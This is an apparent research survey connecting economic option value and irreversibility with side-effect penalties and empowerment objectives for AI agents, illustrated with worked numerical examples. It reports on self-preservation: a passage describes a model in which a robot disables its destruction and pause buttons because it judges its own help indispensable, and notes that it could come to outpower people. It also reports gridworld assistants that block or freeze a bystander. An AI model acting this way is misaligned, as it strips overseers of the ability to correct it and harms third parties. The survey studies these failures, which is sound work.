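Other researchers avoid specifying people's goals by using *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions influence what happens later. Formally, it is the information, in bits, that the person's actions carry about future states. Someone who can reliably choose any of eight outcomes has up to 3 bits of empowerment, and someone whose actions change nothing has 0.

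Amodei and colleagues suggested limiting the agent's empowerment to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues objected that the measure is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions. Later researchers instead rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment.

Preserving the user's options may still harm other people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in small grids with walls and movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence when the assistant was trained than when it acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

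| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when rewarded for the user's empowerment | Disempowered the bystander when helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In others, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment-maximising assistant already expected random movement and so had less reason to stop it.

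Reachability penalties can miss this kind of harm. A state may remain reachable even though the bystander can no longer bring it about, because reaching it now depends on what someone else does.

However, the percentages depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so the trained assistant's failure to help counts as disempowerment. It would not count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

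Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward.

### Counting the goals people can reach

Empowerment measures influence, but not whether people can use it to get what they want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a person's power by the goals the person could attain, given a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. They criticise relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) for taking the agent's perspective.

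For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the discounted probability that the person would attain it. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes among them, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

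In the development example, suppose the possible goals are a wild site and a developed one. Without discounting, a person with a preserved site has 1 bit of power and a person with a developed site has 0. Development reduces the person's power by 1 bit whether the bad payoff is −12 or −1,000, and whether or not anyone will learn the outcome. By the economist's test, this is still a flexibility premium, but on people's flexibility. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent could instead weight the goals by its changing beliefs about what people want, which would bring the measure closer to quasi-option value.

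Their robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting, especially if the action is irreversible. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step by 0.99. Without confirmation, the discounted chance that the person gets what they want is 0.89. One confirmation raises it to 0.96, but a second would lower it slightly because it adds delay and the person may reject a correct command by mistake.

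An agent that preserves people's options may still resist being shut down. In one model, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may disable the pause button too if its help makes a large enough difference. This is reasonable if the robot is right about how useful it is, but if it is wrong, people have lost the means of correcting it.

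The robot may also become more powerful than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham hesitate to call such effects undesirable, because the robot would accept them only when human power increases overall.

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), tested a similar objective in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, even though it did not know which square the person wanted to reach. The gridworld had only one person, so the test could not show how the robot would handle a conflict between people.

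### When people's options conflict

| Objective | Whose abilities count | What it assumes about goals | How it combines people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | The agent's | A set of auxiliary reward functions, often random | It doesn't |
| Others' expected return | Those of people who come later | Possible value functions and their probabilities | Caring coefficients, or the worst case |
| User's empowerment | The user's | Nothing about specific goals | It counts only the user |
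| Human power | Everyone's | A set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them | A total that gives more weight to people with less power |

The economist's planner has already resolved conflicts between people by adding everyone's gains and losses into one net benefit. An agent that preserves several people's options needs an explicit rule for resolving them, and the choice of rule can change what the agent does.

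Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of six agents who enter from different places and want to play with the same doll. If the first agent maximises the average return, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it maximises the worst return, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would harm one of the others.

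Strong concern for one person can also harm another. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. An agent that gives the gardener no weight walks across the garden, and one that gives the gardener a weight of 1 walks around it. An agent that gives the gardener a weight of 10 accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer route too.

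Heitzig and Potham limit such trade-offs by defining the total power of a group as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and everyone starts with 1 bit. If one person falls to 0 bits, no gain to a single other person can make up for it. But two others can make up for it if each rises above 2 bits, the equivalent of more than four certain choices. A robot with this objective could therefore take away one person's last choice if doing so gave enough new choices to two others.

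## What if doing nothing is also irreversible?

In the development example, the site stays wild until the planner decides, so the planner gives up only the early payoff from developing by waiting. In many real decisions, something permanent happens whether or not anyone acts. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) gives the example of nuclear waste. A government can spend money it can't recover on an underground repository, or it can leave the waste at the power plants, where people receive low levels of radiation exposure that can't be undone.

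### Sunk costs against lasting pollution

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described two opposite reasons for caution when a planner is uncertain how harmful pollution is and expects to learn more. The planner may want to emit less now, because nobody can remove the pollution if it turns out to be harmful. But the planner may want to spend less on pollution control, because that money is lost if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Cutting emissions requires that spending, so the planner can't do both.

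Each irreversibility matters only if later news would make the planner want to reverse course. Lasting pollution matters if bad news would make the planner want less pollution than would remain even if all emissions stopped. Sunk spending matters if good news would make the planner want to get rid of equipment faster than it wears out.

In *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, Pindyck (2000) asked when a government should adopt a policy that has a sunk cost. Delay also causes a permanent loss, because the government gives up the "sunk benefit" of preventing damage through early adoption. Basei and colleagues built on this model, and a simple version without their uncertainty about the trend shows how the sunk cost and sunk benefit combine.

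Suppose each unit of accumulated pollution costs society X a year, where X fluctuates randomly with volatility σ but has no trend. The pollution decays at a rate δ. The government can pay I, once, to cut annual emissions permanently by an amount E. If the interest rate is r, the expected saving is

X · E / [ r(r + δ) ]

because each unit not emitted saves X/(r + δ), and the government avoids E units every year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the policy as soon as this saving exceeded I. A government that can wait should hold out until the saving reaches m · I, where

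m = g / (g − 1)

and g is the positive solution of ½σ²g(g − 1) = r. With an interest rate of 4%, m takes these values:

| Volatility σ | Required ratio of saving to cost, m |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2 |
| 40% | 3.73 |

The pollution's persistence, by contrast, favors acting sooner. The expected saving is twice as large for a pollutant that never decays as for one that decays at 4% a year, which exactly offsets the effect of 20% volatility. At that volatility, the government should therefore act on the permanent pollutant at the same X as it would on the decaying one if there were no uncertainty.

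In this version, lasting pollution raises the expected benefit of acting but has no option value of its own, because each unit does the same harm however much pollution there already is. If each unit does more harm as pollution builds up, a low pollution level also keeps options open, and the overall effect of uncertainty is harder to predict. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that the decision to invest depends on both the type and the level of uncertainty. When uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects, and there is no simple irreversibility effect.

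### When pollution matters more than sunk capital

Narain and Fisher (1999) concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* that lasting pollution affects the best emission rate more than sunk capital does. They cite an estimate that 13–18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years.

The planner in their model can spend a fixed income on consumption or on equipment that reduces emissions. Consumption causes pollution, and a catastrophe may occur at any time and permanently reduce wellbeing to zero.

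Making the equipment harder to convert back into consumption did not change the long-run rate of investment, because a planner who replaces worn-out equipment every year has no wish to convert it. Making the pollution decay more slowly increased investment. In the model, the total harm from one more unit of pollution is its annual harm divided by the sum of the interest rate, the decay rate and the yearly chance of catastrophe. If these are 4%, 5% and 1%, the total is 10 times the annual harm, rising to 20 times if the pollution never decays.

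Narain and Fisher illustrated the result about sunk capital with a small simulation. Whether the equipment was convertible made no difference to consumption when the planner started with little of it. When the planner started with a lot, consumption was higher at first and then lower if the equipment was convertible, but it reached the same long-run level either way.

These results don't measure quasi-option value, because the planner never gets to act on new information. Narain and Fisher report an "irreversibility effect", but they mean a change in emissions that the irreversibilities cause even without learning. They left learning out because it would have made a model with both capital and pollution too hard to solve analytically.

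The comparison also depends on definitions. Kolstad counted capital as sunk if it was durable, whereas Narain and Fisher counted it as sunk if it was very costly to convert to another use. They point out that durable equipment may still be cheap to convert. Their results don't hold under the definitions of sunk capital and lasting pollution that other economists had used.

### A leaking pipe

An agent can face both kinds of irreversibility at once. Suppose a pipe is leaking and a repair costs 4 now. There is a 30% chance that the leak is serious. If it is, waiting one period causes damage of 10, after which the repair still costs 4, and never repairing it costs 20 in total. If the leak is harmless, leaving it alone costs nothing.

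If the agent waits and learns how serious the leak is, it will repair only a serious one, for an expected cost of 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. If it waits and learns nothing, its best choice is never to repair the pipe, for an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6. (Repairing it later anyway would have an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 4 = 7.) The quasi-option value of waiting is therefore 6 − 4.2 = 1.8.

Repairing now costs only 4, so the agent should repair now even if it is certain to learn more by waiting. Traeger's test gives the same answer, because repairing now saves 2 compared with never repairing, which is more than the quasi-option value of 1.8.

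Learning could still change the decision if the numbers were slightly different. If the chance of a serious leak were 25%, waiting would cost 3.5 with learning and 5 without. The agent should then wait if it will learn more and repair the pipe now if it won't.

The full quasi-option value of 1.8 favours waiting only because the agent can't recover any of the repair cost. Suppose it could recover 2 by selling the parts if the leak proved harmless. Repairing now and learning later would then have an expected cost of 4 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.6. Information would be worth 1.4 after a repair and 1.8 after waiting, so the premium on waiting would fall to 0.4.

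As in the simple pollution model, the permanence of the water damage affects the decision through the ordinary expected cost of waiting, not through quasi-option value. If a clean-up could halve the first period's damage to 5 at no cost, waiting with learning would cost 2.7 and would be the better choice, but quasi-option value would still be 1.8.

An agent that already takes learning into account compares 4 with 4.2, so any extra charge above 0.2 on the repair makes it wait. An agent that ignores learning compares 4 with 6. With the economist's charge of 1.8, it still correctly chooses the repair, but a charge above 2 makes it wait.

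### Why option penalties favour the leak

With a stepwise-inaction baseline, attainable utility preservation (AUP) never penalises doing nothing, even if that will flood the building. But it does penalise the repair, because the repair spends money that the agent might have saved.

To calculate the penalty, suppose that there is one auxiliary reward function for each of the two possible cases, with the repair bill included, and that the agent will know which case it is in by the next period.

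| Best attainable result | Serious leak (30%) | Harmless leak (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| After repairing now | −4 | −4 |
| After doing nothing now | −14 | 0 |
| Change caused by the repair | +10 | −4 |

With these probabilities, the expected penalty is 2.8λ if it counts only losses and 5.8λ if it counts both gains and losses. More than half of the second figure comes from penalizing the agent for preventing the damage.

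An agent that plans for learning will leave the pipe leaking if λ is above about 0.07 with the first penalty, or 0.03 with the second. For an agent that ignores learning, the thresholds are about 0.71 and 0.34. An inaction baseline that runs from the start gives the same penalties here because the agent has not yet acted, so the two baselines coincide.

Lindner and colleagues describe a related bias in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. If moving about eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline and incurs a large penalty. The agent then does nothing unless λ is very small, in which case it may cause real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions instead of comparing two particular histories. This would average out random changes, but as of 2021 they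 knew of no method that did this.

### How a fixed baseline cancels out

The objective that Turner and colleagues derived in 2022 avoids this bias, although it too includes an inaction baseline. At each step i, the baseline subtracts [p / (1 − p)] · A(sᵢ∅) from the agent's score, where A is average attainable utility and sᵢ∅ is the state at that step if the agent had done nothing from the start. With the discount factor (1 − p)γ, the total subtracted is

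[p / (1 − p)] · Σᵢ ((1 − p)γ)ⁱ · A(sᵢ∅)

This sum depends on the starting state and what would happen if the agent did nothing, but not on what the agent does. It therefore lowers every policy's total by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. In the proof, Turner and colleagues introduce the baseline by subtracting this constant.

The remaining term, A(sᵢ), is the average attainable utility of the agent's own state. If the agent lets the building flood, A(sᵢ) falls, which lowers the agent's score, so the objective counts the full loss caused by inaction.

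The cancellation requires gains to offset losses. In the leaking pipe example, the baseline could be either doing nothing or repairing the pipe at once. The two penalties that don't let gains offset losses favour whichever of these actions the designer chose as the baseline.

| What the penalty counts | Baseline is doing nothing | Baseline is repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | Repair: 2.8λ; wait: 0 | Repair: 0; wait: 3λ |
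| Gains and losses both penalised | Repair: 5.8λ; wait: 0 | Repair: 0; wait: 5.8λ |
| Gains offset losses | Repair: bonus of 0.2λ; wait: 0 | Repair: 0; wait: 0.2λ |

In the last row, repairing comes out ahead by 0.2λ with either baseline, in line with its true advantage of 0.2.

The baseline must also be fixed in advance. A stepwise baseline changes with the agent's earlier actions, so its terms no longer add up to the same constant for every policy.

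### When there is no safe way to do nothing

A cleaning robot can usually stop without causing harm. Lindner and colleagues contrast it with an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing will probably cause a crash. They consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with letting go of the controls. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start can have the same problem, because an agent that takes over from a human driver starts in a moving car.

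An unsafe baseline can also make the penalty too small. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, an agent that tears up a carpet to reach a leaking pipe may incur no penalty if the leak would have ruined the carpet, even if a more careful repair would have saved it.

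Penalising gains makes driving harder still. If a crash would end the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, steering round a bend preserves abilities that the agent would lose by doing nothing. Disabling an off-switch does the same, so the penalty that discourages the agent from resisting shutdown also discourages it from avoiding a crash. This follows from AUP's formula, but none of the gridworld experiments tested it.

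For an agent that controls a ventilator in intensive care, "doing nothing" could mean either keeping the last settings or delivering no more breaths. The first may be safe for several minutes, but the second is dangerous almost immediately, so the designer's choice between them largely determines what the penalty measures.

### Choosing a better default

One remedy is to replace inaction with a safer default policy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the driving agent, but note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, but warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

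An older definition by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein compares the agent's effects with a world in which nobody had ever deployed it. In that world a person would be driving the car and a nurse would be adjusting the ventilator, so this baseline is often much safer than one in which the machine stops working. But it is difficult to use because the designer has to predict what those people would have done.

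A safer default can still lead to the wrong choice if the penalty counts only losses. With repair as the baseline, the leaking-pipe agent incurs a penalty of 3λ for waiting. If the chance of a serious leak were 25% and news were coming, waiting would be better than repairing by 0.5. The penalty for waiting would fall to 2.5λ, but the agent would still repair the pipe whenever λ was above 0.2.

### Omissions and interference

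*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* instead holds that the agent isn't responsible for bad outcomes it didn't cause. The paper's filter therefore gives the agent no credit for preserving a future task that would have become impossible by default.

The filter worked well in gridworld tests. The agent took the sushi off the conveyor belt in every episode without the filter and in none with it. In a version that used a neural network to approximate the reward, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. It did not change the average number of side effects in the other environments.

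However, none of these environments contained a harm that would happen by default and that the agent should have prevented. If a building has a serious leak, every future task that needs a dry floor becomes impossible by default, so the filter removes those tasks and the agent gets no reward from them for repairing the pipe. The designer would have to include the repair in the task reward. This is easy for a known leak, but the penalty was supposed to cover harms that the designer hadn't thought of.

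The opposite remedy is to penalise the agent for omissions, which a starting-state baseline already does. From the start, the best attainable result is −4 if the leak is serious and 0 if it is harmless. Relative to these results, repairing now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 and waiting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the penalty correctly favours the repair by 0.2λ. No action can beat the best result available from the start, so there are no gains to ignore, and the baseline cancels out again.

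But the same baseline made agents take the sushi. The person eating the sushi and the leak flooding the building both destroy options without any action by the agent. People want the first but not the second, and a measure that gives every state equal weight doesn't capture that difference.

An agent that used its beliefs about what people want could still interfere. Suppose the dish is meant for somebody else with probability q. Giving it to the right person is worth 1, or 0.9 if the diner at the end of the belt gets it late, and giving it to the wrong person is worth 0. If the agent won't find out whose dish it is, it should take it only if q is above 50%. If it can find out after taking the dish, and return it late if necessary, it should take it whenever q is above about 9%.

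The prospect of learning therefore makes this agent more willing to interfere, which is the correct use of option value given its beliefs. If the designer finds the behaviour absurd, it is probably because everyone in a sushi restaurant knows that q is close to zero, and an agent with random or equally weighted goals doesn't know this.

A compromise would be to penalize an agent for omissions only when they affect something it has been put in charge of. The driving agent would be responsible for the car and its passengers, and the ventilator agent for its patient, but neither would have to prevent every other loss it could foresee. The designer would still have to list the agent's responsibilities, though that list should be much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong. No published side-effect penalty appears to work this way.

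The agent could also ask someone whether the leak is serious. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. If the agent can get an answer at once, asking first costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 plus the cost of the question, which is less than the cost of an immediate repair if the question costs less than 2.8. If the answer will take a full period, the pipe leaks while the agent waits, which costs at least 4.2, so the agent should repair the pipe first.

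## When does the prospect of learning favour the less flexible choice?

The prospect of learning favours the less flexible choice when information will be worth more after that choice than after the flexible one. The reverse is true in the development example, where learning the outcome is worth 5 to a planner whose site is still wild and nothing to one who has already developed it. The prospect of learning also favoured waiting in the leaking pipe example, although the agent should still repair the pipe at once because waiting is expensive.

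### What the irreversibility effect claims

A planner chooses a first action x, receives a signal about the uncertain payoffs, and then chooses a second action. Let x_more be the best first action if the signal will be more informative, x_less the best one if it will be less informative, and x_flex the first action that leaves the most freedom later. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say that the effect holds if

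|x_more − x_flex| ≤ |x_less − x_flex|

Better information should therefore move the best first action towards the most flexible one or leave it unchanged. In the development example, x is the share of the site developed now and x_flex is 0. The planner develops nothing if news is coming and the whole site otherwise, so the effect holds.

The definition compares first actions, not payoffs. Free information never hurts a lone planner, even in a reversal, where the planner makes the best use of the information by committing more now.

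### Where information is worth most

De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains the direction of the effect by splitting the value of a first action in two:

V_more(x) = V_less(x) + Δ(x)

V_more(x) and V_less(x) are the values of starting with x under the more and less informative signals, if the planner chooses well afterwards. Δ(x) is the value the better signal adds after a start at x. If Δ falls as x rises, the better-informed planner has an extra reason to keep x low, so the best x can't be higher than it was under the less informative signal. De Lara credits the approach to Jones and Ostroy (1984). In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) likewise conclude that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility.

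In the development example, developing a share d now is worth d if the planner learns nothing and 5 − 4d if the planner learns the outcome. Learning therefore adds 5(1 − d), which falls steadily from 5 to 0 as d rises from 0 to 1. The quasi-option value is the amount added at d = 0.

More options do not always make information more valuable. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that adding one action to a decision raises the value of information if and only if it makes the decision-maker more sensitive to information.

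Suppose the planner could buy a right to sell the wild site for 3 next period, whatever it turns out to be worth. A planner who learns nothing would use the right and get 3. A planner who learns the outcome would develop in the good case and sell in the bad one, for an average of 6.5. Information is now worth 3.5 instead of 5, because the guaranteed sale already protects the planner from a bad outcome.

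This is enough to reverse the choice. If the right costs 1.8, a planner who will learn nothing should buy it, because the total is then 1.2, compared with 1 from developing now. A planner who will learn the outcome should not buy it, because it would lower the total from 5 to 4.7. The prospect of learning favours having fewer options here because the information provides some of the benefit that the extra option would have provided.

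### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition that determines the direction without comparing particular signals. Let b be the planner's beliefs when the second choice comes, and let

J(x, b) = max over y of E_b[ B₂(x, y, θ) ]

This is the best expected later benefit after first action x. The planner picks the second action y from those that x has left available, and E_b averages over θ using the beliefs b. Write J_x for the slope of J with respect to x, which is the later gain or loss from a little more x now. Then

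- if J_x is concave in b, x_more ≤ x_less
- if J_x is convex in b, x_more ≥ x_less

The condition works because a more informative signal spreads the planner's later beliefs further apart without changing their average. Spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average output. If J_x is concave, better information therefore makes extra x look worse on average, and the planner chooses less of it. With a convex J_x, the planner chooses more. (The theorem also assumes that J is concave and smooth in x, and that there is a single best first action.)

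In the development example, beliefs reduce to q, the chance of the good outcome. If q is above 6/11, the planner will want to develop the whole site later anyway, so having developed some of it early makes no difference to later benefits. If q is lower, the planner is stuck with whatever is already developed. So

J_d = min( 0, 22q − 12 )

The slope rises from −12 to 0 as q increases and then stays there, so it is concave in q. Without learning, q stays at 50% and the slope is −1. With full learning, q becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the slope averages −6. Adding the immediate payoff of 2 gives +1 without learning and −4 with full learning, so the planner should develop only if no information will arrive.

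Many problems satisfy neither half of the condition, because J_x is concave for some beliefs and convex for others. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, state that the condition is necessary and sufficient, while Narain and colleagues, who are asking a different question, say it is only sufficient. Gollier and colleagues ask when every improvement in information moves the first action in the same direction, which requires J_x to be concave or convex throughout. Narain and colleagues ask about one particular improvement, which may lower the average of J_x even if J_x is not concave everywhere.

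J_x is also hard to work with because it already contains the solution to the later problem. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich replace it with a necessary and sufficient condition on the model's basic ingredients. They also prove that whether the prospect of learning favours flexibility is generally ambiguous, and they identify every kind of model in which it is not. These include the classic models in the literature, which may be why the effect once looked so general.

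### When development produces the information

In the cases so far, information arrives regardless of what the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann, in their reply to Freeman, call this independent learning. They call learning dependent when development itself produces the information, as drilling for oil does. They agree with Freeman, and with Miller and Lad, who made the point separately, that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

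A pilot variant of the development example shows by how much. Suppose no news will arrive on its own, but developing a tenth of the site reveals the payoff before the second choice. Payoffs are proportional to the area developed. The pilot earns 0.2 now. In the good case the planner develops the rest and gets the full 10, and in the bad case the planner stops and loses 1.2. The pilot is therefore worth

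0.2 + ½(10) + ½(−1.2) = 4.6

| First choice | Worth without learning | Added by learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the whole site | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Develop a tenth | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Develop everything | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The value of information rises and then falls as the developed share grows. Preserving everything keeps the most options open, but the planner will never find out which one to use. If the planner develops everything, they find out too late. Waiting for free news is worth 5p, where p is the chance that the news arrives, and the pilot is better than waiting unless p is above 92%.

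A planner who can't learn would develop the whole site, so the pilot is the cautious choice by comparison. But if the immediate payoff from full development is 0.5 instead of 2, full development is worth −0.5, and that planner leaves the site alone. The pilot is worth 4.45, so the prospect of learning raises the developed share from zero to a tenth.

Fisher and Hanemann stress that the right amount of development depends on the "information production function", meaning how much the planner learns from each amount of development. Freeman assumed that any development reveals the payoff. A pilot that covers a share f of the site is then worth 5 − 4f, so the smallest possible pilot is best. If a pilot of size f has a chance f of revealing the payoff, it is worth 6f − 5f², and the best share to develop is 60%. If the chance is the square root of f, so that the planner learns the most from the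 first few hectares, the best share falls to about 42%.

Fisher and Hanemann doubt that dependent learning is typical of environmental decisions. The main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy, and scientists can usually study that without developing anything. They treat this as an empirical question, though, and do not count cases.

Dependent learning lies outside the irreversibility effect as defined above, because that definition compares only signals whose quality doesn't depend on the first action. The same is true of Epstein's condition.

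### When the first choice raises the stakes

Reversals also occur when the information arrives regardless of the first action, if that action affects later welfare directly as well as limiting later choices. Emitting a pollutant that builds up over time does both, because the emissions add to later damage and nobody can remove them by emitting a negative amount later.

Suppose emissions e bring a benefit of e − e²/2 in each of two periods. Damage comes at the end and equals θ(e₁ + e₂)²/2, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A planner who will never learn θ should emit 0.5 in each period. A planner who will learn θ before the second period should emit 0.6 in the first, then 1 in the second if the pollution is harmless or 0.2 if it is harmful.

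The better-informed planner pollutes more at first because the coming news makes early pollution less dangerous. Without news, total emissions are 1, and one more unit adds expected damage of 0.5. With news, the planner will cut total emissions to 0.8 if θ is 1, so one more unit adds damage of 0.8 in that case and 0.4 on average. The value of learning θ is (1 + e₁)²/24, which rises with early emissions because knowing how harmful pollution is matters more when there is more of it.

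Irreversibility does not affect this result, because the planner still wants to emit 0.2 in the harmful case, so the rule against negative emissions never binds. If the harmful value of θ is raised to 4, the rule does bind, because a planner who learned that the harmful case was true would want to remove some of the earlier pollution.

| First-period emissions | No learning | Learning, and pollution is removable | Learning, and pollution is permanent |
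|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful case is θ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Harmful case is θ = 4 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

When θ may be 4, permanence makes the informed planner more careful, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect, but early emissions are still higher than without learning. Epstein's condition is inconclusive here because the direct effect of pollution makes J_x convex, while the ban on negative emissions adds a concave bend.

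The same difficulty arises in climate economics. Several economists had argued from the irreversibility effect that governments should cut emissions more now if they expect the science to improve. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither half of Epstein's condition. In the paper's numerical model, the prospect of learning made smaller cuts now optimal for most parameter values.

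Gollier and colleagues think the ban on negative emissions will seldom matter for the climate. They consider it more likely that heavy emissions today will force expensive cuts later than that anyone will want to go below zero. If so, the effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified is weak in this case, and the direct effects of accumulated pollution determine the result.

### When better information makes people worry less

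The planner in the emissions example only adds up benefits and damage. Gollier and colleagues studied people who also care about risk, to find out whether economics supports the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration, this principle is a rule against postponing cost-effective protection because of scientific uncertainty.

In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. Their total utility is

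u(c₁) + E[ v( c₂ − x(kc₁ + c₂) ) ]

where c₁ and c₂ are consumption in the two periods, k is the share of early consumption that is still harmful later, and x is the unknown damage per unit. Scientists report on x before people choose c₂.

The prospect of that report has two opposing effects on early consumption. People expect to be better off because they will be able to adjust c₂ to the evidence, so they feel less need to hold back now. But they will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad, and this variability in future consumption gives them a reason to build up a reserve.

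The strength of the first effect depends on *absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′. The strength of the second depends on *absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. If the risk is small, or if x can take only two values, better information reduces early consumption if and only if

P ≥ 2A

For people with constant relative risk aversion γ and wealth w, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), the two effects cancel and information makes no difference.

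For larger risks with many possible values, this test is reliable only within a family of utility functions that includes the constant-γ ones. For any other utility function, Gollier and colleagues prove that learning calls for more caution in some cases and less in others, so attitudes to risk alone can't determine which.

Adding the ban on negative consumption strengthens the case for caution if P is at least 2A. Otherwise it works against the first effect. Gollier and colleagues illustrated this with a signal that ranged from useless to accurate enough to move a 50% chance of high damage to either 70% or 30%.

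| γ | As information improves, without the ban | As information improves, with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Early consumption falls from 10 to 4 | It falls from 10 to below 2 |
| 1 | No change | It falls once the signal is accurate enough |
| 2 | It rises | It falls over one range and rises over another |

The irreversibility effect is the only effect at work in the middle row. The last row matters more in practice if people are fairly averse to risk. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30.

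### How often does the effect fail?

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the failures of the irreversibility effect. They defend the effect partly on the basis of what counts as flexible. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines now and hires workers later, after learning the price of its product. The prospect of learning lowers investment if workers can easily replace machines and raises it if they can't. The direction changes at an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 − μ), where μ measures returns to scale. Epstein took this change as evidence against the irreversibility effect.

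But the firm can neither buy nor sell machines later, so it isn't obvious whether a large or a small stock leaves it more freedom. Narain and colleagues measure the firm's flexibility by the range of output it can produce by changing its workforce. They prove that a small stock of machines gives the wider range in exactly the cases where learning lowers investment, and a large stock does in the others. By this measure, the prospect of learning favours the more flexible choice in every case. The drawback is that one can't tell which choice is more flexible by counting the actions it leaves available, without knowing how those actions affect the results the firm cares about.

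They accept two kinds of failure, one of which is an example by Freixas and Laffont that they consider unlike any ordinary economic problem. In it, benefits rise and fall repeatedly as the second action increases.

The other comes from a problem about saving. A person divides wealth between consumption and saving over three periods. The return on first-period savings is certain. The return on second-period savings is uncertain at first, but the person learns it before choosing how much to save in the second period. Saving more in the first period is the flexible choice. Someone who doesn't mind uneven consumption will save more then if they expect to learn the later return, so that they can take advantage of a high one. Someone who wants steady consumption will save less, because the information will help them divide money between the last two periods, and they bring some of this gain forward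 by consuming more in the first.

Economists measure this willingness to accept uneven consumption by the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*. The effect can fail when this elasticity is below 1. In the usual utility functions the elasticity equals 1/γ, so a low elasticity always goes with a high aversion to risk. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations with more general preferences. Savings never fell with learning when the elasticity was above 1, whatever the person's aversion to risk. This supports their view that risk aversion is not the cause, at least in the savings problem.

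They call this exception special because cost-benefit analysis normally just adds up discounted benefits, and they say the irreversibility effect still holds under that approach. The emissions example is a counterexample, because learning raises early emissions even though the benefits add up over time in the ordinary way, they have no waves, and the planner is indifferent to risk. Their 2002 paper does not discuss Ulph and Ulph's climate model. The criterion in their 2005 paper gives the right answer, because information about pollution is more valuable to a planner who has emitted more.

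The defence is sound for a single site whose plots do not affect one another, where the prospect of independent news favours preservation. It is much weaker for choices that change the size of a later risk. Gollier and Treich conclude that, because of such effects, the general advice to keep more flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis".

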